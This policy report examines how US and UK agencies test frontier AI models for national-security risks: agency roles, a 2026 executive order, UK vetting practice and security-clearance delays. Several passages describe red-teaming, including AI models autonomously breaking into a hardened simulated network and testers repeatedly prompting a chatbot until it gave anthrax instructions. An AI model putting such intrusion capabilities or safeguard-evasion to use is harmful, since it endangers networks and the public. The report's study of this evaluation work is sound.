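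Each member of the taskforce contributes experts, equipment and other resources. Members develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. According to NIST's May announcement, evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly comment on them through the taskforce.

If a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, CAISI's own staff can measure how well the model finds software flaws or answers chemistry questions. An NSA specialist on the taskforce can then advise on whether the tasks resemble what foreign hackers do. If the specialist cannot explain the advice without revealing intelligence, that part of the work has to move to cleared staff in an approved facility. The NSA or a national laboratory could run it on a classified system, which the agreements allow.

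This route is an inference from NIST's descriptions. NIST has not said how often cleared members join a test, or whether anyone has copied a company's model onto a member's classified network. The need-to-know rule still applies between members of the taskforce.

### The dispute over who should test

The arrangement came under strain in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from general release. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models. One source called the struggle between Commerce and the national security aides a "knife fight".

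*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials resisted, according to Defense One (2026). CAISI's announcement of its three new agreements then disappeared from the web within days. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found an error message in its place, and later a link that led to CAISI's general site. The Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Uren.

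The intelligence agencies had a good case for a role in cyber testing. They employ skilled hackers and know what foreign hackers can do. They also have the clearances and secure networks that a civilian office would have to acquire. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for the agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and defence, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*.

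Commerce could point to its head start, having built testing methods and relationships with developers since 2024. Uren adds that AI's risks extend far beyond cybersecurity, and that the NSA does not specialise in biological and chemical weapons. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISSI was the right home for evaluation and that giving it a strong role could help cooperation with other countries. OpenAI and others in the industry also wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluating, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

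The industry's preference deserves somewhat less weight because companies may simply find a standards body easier to deal with than a spy agency. But it still matters in practice because testing is voluntary. Testers see only the unreleased models that developers choose to share, and even an agency with excellent hackers would learn little without access to those models.

Himes thought Commerce should also have a role, and Uren concluded that the intelligence agencies should take part without owning model assessment. That seems right, because the argument for the NSA depends on cyber expertise and secret intelligence. It supports putting the NSA in charge of classified cyber tests, but not tests of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

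### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump settled the cyber part of the dispute with an order on 2 June 2026, largely in the NSA's favour. Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the new system. Commerce, through the director of NIST, is one of several offices they must consult. The Treasury's role is surprising because, as Horizon notes, it had little involvement in AI policy six months earlier, before its secretary, Scott Bessent, took up the threat that Mythos posed to banks.

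The three bodies had 60 days to complete two tasks, the first of which was to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of Defense, but the order gives none of them a veto. It does not require the director to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so NIST has a say in designing the benchmark but no guaranteed role in applying it.

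The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure get early use of the model for defence.

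The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers a week of access still counts as taking part. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

Breaking Defense reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it because he feared it would slow American companies down. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the cut because developers could now comply without delaying a release. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out, however, that testers may disagree with a developer about how serious a flaw is, and that nobody knows what happens if the period ends before they finish.

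NSM-25 gave NNSA 30 days to finish its first evaluation after receiving a model "at an appropriate classification level", so the 30 days began only once the model was on a system approved for the work. Under Trump's order, the 30 days also include any time officials spend moving a model onto a classified system, unless the developer has let them start earlier.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This only prevents officials from citing the section as their authority, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing that news reports often describe. Later in June, Commerce used its separate power over exports to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

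The order's biggest omission is that its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could give excellent advice on nerve agents and still fall below it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, collect this and other objections from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman wants the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and sees no apparent role for independent evaluators who could share the work. O'Brien worries about models that companies use internally and never release. The access period is counted back from a planned release, so these models would have no access period.

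The White House said it had finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

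The replacement deals mainly with how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but parts of it cover testing. The NSA, through the Department of Defense, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI for national security, at the appropriate classification levels. Officials also had to plan new high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range", if Congress provides the money. Several agencies, including the NSA through its AI centre, were to offer willing companies joint red-teaming exercises and help with vetting their staff.

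But Trump did not repeat Biden's division of the work by type of weapon. The public text contains no instruction to NNSA to test models for nuclear risk and no plan for classified chemical and biological tests, and it does not mention Commerce. The duty to send results to the civilian centre within 30 days lapsed along with Biden's memorandum.

Agencies may well be continuing their testing. Trump's NSPM-11 does not change their legal powers, and it provides for a classified annex that could contain assignments for them. CAISI's mission statement also still includes coordinating with the other agencies. The TRAINS Taskforce's position is less certain, because NIST had described it as a way to carry out the approach that Biden's memorandum directed. NSPM-11 does not abolish the taskforce or give it a new basis.

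CAISI leads the unclassified tests in chemistry and biology, but no current public directive names an agency to lead the classified ones.

### The NSA and the Super Intelligence Security Center

The NSA has the clearest authority over classified cyber tests and, in Horizon's judgement, one of the government's strongest groups of technical cyber specialists. Its AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, to match the administration's new preferred term for AI. The centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors and other companies. Before the name change, Horizon reported that the centre was working with CAISSI on evaluations and advising a joint NSA and Cyber Command project on how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified systems.

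The two centres still cooperate in public. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) announced guidance it wrote with CAISSI, CISA and others on incidents during AI training and testing. The guidance sets out ten practices for when an AI agent does something significant that its user did not intend, such as breaking into another system or copying out sensitive data. Secure test facilities have to prevent such actions as well as espionage.

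NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. Only the second clearly requires the company's model to move onto government computers.

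The White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, so the NSA will not get them through it. Anyone can download such a model once its developer publishes it, but by then it is too late to test it before release. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are the main publicly known government tests of open-weight models.

Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This work continues despite a legal dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, when another part of the government blocked it during the dispute over export controls,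 even though the agency had cleared staff and secure computers.

Such work gives the NSA practical knowledge that it could not get from a questionnaire. It also gives the agency competing interests, because its director decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment while its hackers want the most capable models for their own operations. No public evidence suggests that this has distorted a decision, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a distortion because the benchmark and the operations are both secret.

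The NSA's most obvious gap is expertise in biology and chemistry. It has not published how many people test AI models, which rooms and systems they use, or how many models they have tested.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October 2026 the intelligence agencies' influence has grown again, at least formally. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The next day, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This gave him a say in the questions that Commerce and the spy agencies had fought over in May.

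The Super Intelligence Force is a task force with no known laboratory or testers so far. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in February 2027. Clayton leads the force with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. Michael is to build an early-warning system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) to the government.

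Stan adds that the force decided at its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models. Including biosecurity could eventually correct the June order's narrow focus on cybersecurity, but the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

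Clayton will also run a working group on an accord that AI chief executives signed with the White House in September. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. That would move some standard-setting out of government, but an industry body would need the government's help to use classified information.

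None of this publicly changes the agencies' testing roles. The NSA director still makes the decision on covered models under the June order, and CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations.

### NNSA

NNSA is the obvious agency to test AI models for nuclear risks because its specialists already work with Restricted Data. In 2024, it tested Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in a Top Secret environment. It can also draw on the classified facilities and weapons experts at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

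NNSA has not made public how much of this it now devotes to AI testing. Biden's memorandum would have required at least one report a year to the president, summarizing each model evaluation and recommending whether anything needed fixing, but that requirement no longer applies. The June order gives the Department of Energy no role in testing, and the department's tasks under NSPM-11 concern computing, shared data and models, partnerships with companies, and the use of AI for national security.

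NNSA has the cleared people and the buildings, but no current public directive instructs it to test new models or developers to offer them, which is the opposite of CAISSI's problem. Horizon thinks the Department of Energy's role could grow if CAISSI's shrinks. It notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in 2025 that the Departments of Energy and Defense and the intelligence agencies could evaluate AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

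### CISA

CISA's formal role is larger than its resources suggest. Under the June order, it helps develop the classified benchmark, and the NSA director must consult its head before deciding that a model is covered. The order also directs CISA to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This gives CISA a useful perspective on test results. If the NSA finds that a model can exploit a flaw, for example, CISA is better placed to know how many water companies still have it.

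But no public source describes a CISA programme for testing frontier models, or the cleared testers and rooms it would use. The agency has been shrinking. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CISA has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025 and that the administration proposed a further cut of $707 million for fiscal year 2027. Horizon reported in June that the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

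CISA also had to wait for Mythos, the model that prompted the June order. The NSA was already testing it in May, but CISA received full access to the preview version only in June, and without clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. An agency that gets a model a month late can use it for defence, but will struggle to help judge it within a 30-day test period.

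Congress may still change the balance. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated two weeks after the order, provides for voluntary agreements with developers that cover classified and unclassified evaluations. A statute would be harder to undo than Biden's memorandum, which lasted less than 20 months.

| Agency | Role in AI testing | Cleared testers | Secure space for AI tests | Main gap |
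|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Leads unclassified tests, including cyber, biological and chemical ones; may join classified tests | Has advertised for a specialist with Top Secret and SCI access; total **not public** | **Not public** | Money and staff; no guaranteed say in which models are covered |
| NSA | Helps run the classified cyber benchmark; its director decides which models are covered | Many cyber specialists; number testing AI **not public** | Has classified networks; those used for AI tests **not public** | Biological and chemical expertise |
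| NNSA | Nuclear and radiological tests | Nuclear weapons specialists; number testing AI **not public** | Classified sites at three laboratories; capacity for AI tests **not public** | A current public directive to test |
| CISA | Helps develop the cyber benchmark; advises on which models are covered | **Not public** | **Not public** | Staff and permanent leadership |

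## How the UK combines open research with vetted staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is Britain's main public tester of AI models. Like CAISSI, it is a civilian body that relies on developers to provide their models voluntarily. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. Its budget is nearly nine times CAISSI's.

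Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described it as a research organisation with no regulatory powers and no responsibility for decisions to release models. The paper also argued that only governments can test AI for national security risks, because such tests "require access to very sensitive knowledge". The institute therefore had to work with secrets, but it also planned to publish its research and recruit from universities and technology companies around the world. To do both, it vets some of its staff and borrows expertise from agencies that routinely work with secrets.

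### Vetting job by job

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants for non-technical jobs, which involve working less closely with the models, must meet the civil service's stricter nationality requirements, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status.

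Vetting depends on the job, and some jobs need only the basic checks. In *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks every recruit to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard and strongly prefers people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC). Higher levels of vetting are exceptions that the job advertisement must state. This team tests unreleased models, including Claude Mythos Preview, so a researcher can apparently do that work at AISI without clearance for SECRET material.

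The AI Security Institute (AISI) set a stricter vetting requirement for a security engineer in July 2026. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement makes the appointment conditional on a Security Check (SC), probably because the engineer would help to secure the cloud systems, passwords and encryption keys on which everyone else's work depends. Applicants did not need to hold a clearance already, because AISI offered to sponsor them. CAISSI, by contrast, wanted its hacking specialist to already hold a current Top Secret clearance.

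| Check | Who needs it at AISI | Residence in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Everyone | No period stated |
| CTC | Eligibility strongly preferred | Usually 2 years or more |
| SC | Some posts, including the security engineer's | Usually 2 years or more; normally 5 for the security engineer |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Only where the advertisement requires it | Usually 10 years or more |

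AISI has published two different residence periods for the SC without explaining the difference. Applicants usually need two or more years of recent residence, while the security engineer should normally have lived in Britain for the past five. The words "usually" and "normally" suggest that neither figure is a strict minimum. The advertisement refers applicants to the government's guidance on clearance levels for details. Since AISI sets vetting requirements for each job, five years is the safer assumption for the security engineer post, and someone who moved to London three years ago would be wise to ask before applying.

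These periods matter more for AISI than for most of the civil service because AISI recruits abroad. Its red team is led by Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star. A researcher who moves to Britain at 25 would usually not meet the residence requirement for DV until 35.

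The US Department of Energy's rule admits only citizens, while AISI's requirement is based on years of residence. A foreign researcher may therefore be able to meet it by staying in the UK.

### How classified knowledge reaches AISI

Some staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) come from British intelligence agencies, The Star reports. AISI says its technical staff have experience in industry, universities and non-profit laboratories, and mentions the "national security community" only when describing its policy, operations and strategy teams. This suggests that many of the people who build the tests come from open research and many of those who deal with the security agencies come from national security work, though some researchers may also have come from intelligence agencies.

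Former intelligence officers bring judgement about which threats are realistic. They cannot freely pass on the secrets behind that judgement to their colleagues.

For about a year AISI also had a director from an intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, became interim director in October 2025. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. By the end of November 2026 AISI's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a letter to the prime minister under that title (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Jade Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet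 Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

A director from GCHQ can use contacts there to gain access, but the organisation may lose some of those contacts when the director leaves. Partnerships between organisations are likely to last longer.

#### The National Cyber Security Centre

AISI's best-documented security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), so it can draw on an intelligence agency's knowledge while publishing advice that any company can use.

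The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its simulated networks in consultation with the NCSC, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The NCSC also publishes forecasts, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of AI-enabled threats up to 2028.

Neither AISI nor GCHQ has disclosed how many GCHQ staff work on AISI's tests, whether the two run classified tests together, or which rooms and computers they would use.

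#### The defence laboratories

Much less is public about the work on weapons. In its founding paper, the government promised that the institute would draw on "the defence and national security community", without naming an agency. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier AI. Dstl's scientists at Porton Down study defences against chemical and biological weapons, so they could judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, which an AI researcher could not. But AISI's general account of its work does not mention Dstl, and how often Dstl's scientists grade a model's answers is not public.

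The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, has the British experts best placed to test models for nuclear risk, as NNSA did with Claude. AISI's account of its research does not mention the establishment or list nuclear weapons as a subject. Britain may run such tests in secret, rely on American ones, or do neither.

### Zero Energy: how far a published test can go

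On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network, called a cyber range, without human help. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, which requires only basic checks of most recruits, produced *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

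In AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, the designers deliberately left a way in. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range, in April 2026. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to find a weakness that the designers did not know about or had not meant to leave. If every model fails a test like this, the result is harder to interpret because there may be no way in. Two models succeeded on Zero Energy, which makes the third model's failures informative.

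Zero Energy has separate groups of user accounts and computers for corporate work, network management and research. Its defences include encrypted or digitally signed internal traffic, software that monitors each computer for attacks, and a dedicated machine for administrators. Each model started on a computer on this network, without a login for the company's systems. It had to take control of the Windows machines in the research group by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond that goal.

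| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

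A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so this result does not establish that the model always succeeds. But at these prices an attacker could afford several failed runs.

The models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of original research in its earlier ranges.

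OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest cyber category in its own risk framework. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating. One criterion for that category is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal, which Zero Energy tested directly.

A test on an invented network, whose design and results were published, was enough to support a developer's most serious cyber warning. If the NCSC's reviewers drew on classified knowledge, they could help make the network realistic without putting any of that knowledge into it. For example, a specialist can recommend a stronger defence without explaining which foreign hackers prompted the advice. This is an easy way to use secret expertise, and it works because the test can be graded without secret information.

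Publishing the design also lets outsiders find reasons to give the result less weight, and AISI gave several itself. Developers cannot look for such reasons in the classified US benchmark.

### What the range leaves out

#### Defenders who respond

Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team investigated alerts, and no person or AI system tried to remove the intruder. In a real company, a 15-hour intrusion would give an attentive security team time to disconnect a machine or change passwords. The result therefore gives little indication of whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once somebody noticed them.

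#### Real networks

The simulated company was small and kept all its systems on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. It had no real users who might click on a malicious link, and none of the forgotten old machines found in most offices. These differences could bias the result in either direction, because a larger, messier network offers more ways in but is harder to navigate.

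Other flaws made the test easier. AISI had switched off several Windows protections, including one that shields login secrets in a computer's memory, because they did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest security updates. More seriously, a router error let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, in effect starting the attack from inside. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test starts from outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much this error mattered.

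AISI also disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so ChatGPT users could not expect the same performance.

These models may be more capable than the test suggests. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve performance. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

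#### Intelligence on attackers

A cyber range cannot show what real hackers are already doing with AI. The NCSC learns some of this from the incidents that organisations report to it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks since September. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, together with software originally made for testing defences.

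Zero Energy shows that the most capable models can now find a way into a hardened network on their own, while the attackers in the NCSC's incident reports mostly use weaker tools to exploit familiar mistakes faster. How long this difference lasts depends partly on open models. The AI Security Institute found that recent ones matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's skills by about the middle of 2027.

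The public evidence supports that rough forecast but not a more precise one. Officials would also want to know which foreign governments or criminal groups have stolen access to a leading model, what they are trying to break into, and how far they have got. GCHQ may know some of this but could hardly publish it.

The NCSC responded to the public result on the day AISI published it, releasing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* and telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Companies could follow that advice without access to classified information.

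### Does the design work?

AISI's record so far strongly supports hiring first and vetting only where a job requires it. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. CISA did not receive full access until June. Developers seem to value testers' ability to find problems quickly and explain them, which a clearance does not provide.

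Open recruitment also helps AISI hire people even though it pays less than AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Few people with the right skills would accept so much less money, so a citizenship rule would shrink an already small group. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government, but warn that its access to models is under threat because it has no legal power to demand that access.

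The drawback is that many researchers may have to stay out of the most sensitive discussions. Suppose a researcher with only basic checks sees a model use an unusual trick to break into a network. A colleague at GCHQ may know that a foreign intelligence service has been trying to develop the same trick for years, which would make the result far more important, but the colleague cannot explain why. At most, the colleague might ask the researcher to run the test again with a few changes, and a researcher who does not know what the test is for may choose the wrong ones.

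Outsiders cannot judge how often this happens, because AISI has not published how many of its researchers hold an SC or DV. It also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of that work may be classified, and some may be unclassified but contain a developer's trade secrets or instructions that would be dangerous for anyone to have.

The problem is probably smaller in cyber testing than in tests for biological and chemical weapons. The Star describes four AISI experts sending a chatbot many automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax at home. AISI could let a newspaper report this failure of the chatbot's safeguards, but judging whether the instructions would have produced a working weapon might still require a cleared specialist.

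AISI could narrow this gap without requiring DV clearance for every researcher. With SC clearance and supervision, a foreign researcher could join part of a TOP SECRET project after two to five years in Britain instead of ten. This would not help with codeword intelligence or with a new recruit whom AISI needs this year.

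## How long it takes to clear a tester

A US contractor's employee waits about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance, but the government's voluntary programme gives officials access to a new AI model for at most 30 days. Agencies therefore have to test each model with people who already have clearances when it arrives.

ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that defence contractors' staff waited an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance in mid-2026, and 197 days for a Secret one. The government's published figure of 60 days for Top Secret cases in the same period is lower because it covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

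### From application to decision

| Stage | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

In the first stage, the applicant's employer or agency checks the security questionnaire and sends it to the investigators. Officials told GAO that applicants typically need 3 to 10 days to fill in the form, and another 2 to 5 if they have to correct it. Investigators may still send the package back, for example because fingerprints are missing. This added 12.5 days on average from April to June, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials responsible for reforming the clearance system. Investigators sent back 2.9 percent of cases that quarter.

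The 20 days may not include the time the applicant spends on the form. In March 2026, someone asked the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), a committee of officials and contractors, whether the count starts only after the applicant submits the form electronically, and the answer in the minutes was "Correct" (NISPPAC, 2026).

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then carries out the investigation in about 95 percent of cases across the government. About two dozen other agencies, including the NSA, can investigate people themselves, so DCSA's averages may not describe the wait for a tester whom the NSA hires directly.

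Adjudication, the decision itself, now takes longer than the investigation, although an adjudicator mostly reviews a file that somebody else has compiled. This change is recent, since the investigation was still the longer stage in July to September 2025. *DCSA Processing Times*, an analysis by Jones on the blog of another recruitment site, gives a government-wide average of 220 days for Top Secret cases in that period, including 168 for the investigation and 40 for adjudication.

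DCSA caused part of the new delay by working through its investigation backlog so quickly that finished cases piled up at the next stage, adjudication. In March 2026, DCSA's Donna McLeod told the committee that adjudicators had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level ones. The agency planned to close the simple cases first and expected times to improve by the next quarter. Adjudication took an average of 126 days in mid-2026, compared with the government's goal of 15 days, which suggests that any improvement was modest.

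The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed denials for contractors, told the same meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, an agency would eventually have cleared most of the testers it loses to the wait. The checks still serve a purpose, because they may deter people with obvious problems from applying.

### Intelligence access and the polygraph

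After the 243 days, a tester who needs Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) must also get approval from the body that controls the intelligence, and some intelligence agencies require a polygraph as well. Jones found no published figure for how long SCI decisions take. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many candidates wait closer to six months or a year, and sometimes longer for Top Secret.

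Some of this delay is avoidable. Contractors complained at the March meeting that the armed services had left problems with SCI nominations unresolved for more than a year. The Department of the Air Force had meanwhile cut the time by 60 to 80 percent by trying a different process. A defence official estimated that this recovered about $100 million a year in billable contractor time. Paperwork and queues probably accounted for most of the wait, since a cut that large would be hard to achieve if most of the time went into examining the applicant. The official promised to argue for the same approach elsewhere in the military.

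The offensive hacking specialist NIST wanted for CAISI needed a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI. A candidate with no existing clearance would probably have to wait more than eight months to get both.

### Why the official figures disagree

The published figures for Top Secret-level cases in 2026 range from 57 to 243 days:

| Average (days) | Period | Stages | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 | Mid-2026 | All three | All initial cases for defence contractors' staff |
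| 148 | January–March | All three | Fastest 90%, whole government |
| 97 | Mid-2026 | Investigation | All initial cases for defence contractors' staff |
| 82 | April–June | Investigation | All initial cases |
| 67 | April–June | Investigation | Fastest 90% |
| 60 | April–June | Investigation | Fastest 90%, from a supplement to the same report |
| 57 | January–March | Investigation | Fastest 90%, as first reported |

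Congress introduced the "fastest 90 percent" measure in 2004. It left out the slowest tenth of cases, which the Performance Accountability Council began including with its April to June figures. If the fastest nine-tenths of Top Secret investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged roughly 217 days, or about seven months, for the investigation alone.

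AI specialists may be more likely than most applicants to wait a long time for clearance. The questionnaire asks about foreign contacts and past addresses, and many researchers have studied abroad or work with foreign colleagues. Investigators therefore have more to check, including some records held overseas.

The difference between 67 and 60 days is harder to explain. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives the lower number for what appears to be the same measure. The figures for the previous quarter differ even more. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March announced the fastest investigations in more than a decade, at 57 days for Top Secret, but three months later the council's table put the same quarter at 90 days. According to the first report, investigators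 had reached 57 days "by the end of the quarter", so that figure may be a late snapshot and the 90 days an average over all three months. The council does not explain the change. Someone planning a testing team should use the 82 days and then add the other two stages.

Even so, clearance times have fallen over the past year. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reported that the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances across the government took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The comparable average a year later was 148 days, and the council projected little change for April to June. The government's new target is 75 days.

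The improvement may not last, because DCSA's backlog has started to grow again. The council's main report shows it rising from 101,000 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 121,000 in the second, and its supplement puts the second-quarter figure above 152,000. Both attribute the growth partly to alerts about people who already hold clearances. The government now checks these people's records continuously instead of reinvestigating them every few years, and somebody has to follow up the alerts. The council warns that investigations could slow as a result.

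A new computer system is supposed to help by deciding simple cases automatically. The Department of Defense planned to finish it in 2019. Czyz reports that the department now expects to finish developing it in fiscal year 2027, and that the wider reform of vetting has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

### What the auditors found

GAO examined the data behind the official figures in December 2025 and found much of it wrong. It used seven agencies' data for April to June 2024 to recalculate 42 statistics on how long clearances took, and found 36 of them inaccurate. About a third of the inaccurate statistics were off by 20 percent or more, and the worst was off by 63 percent. GAO chose the agencies deliberately rather than at random, so these results don't give an error rate for the whole government.

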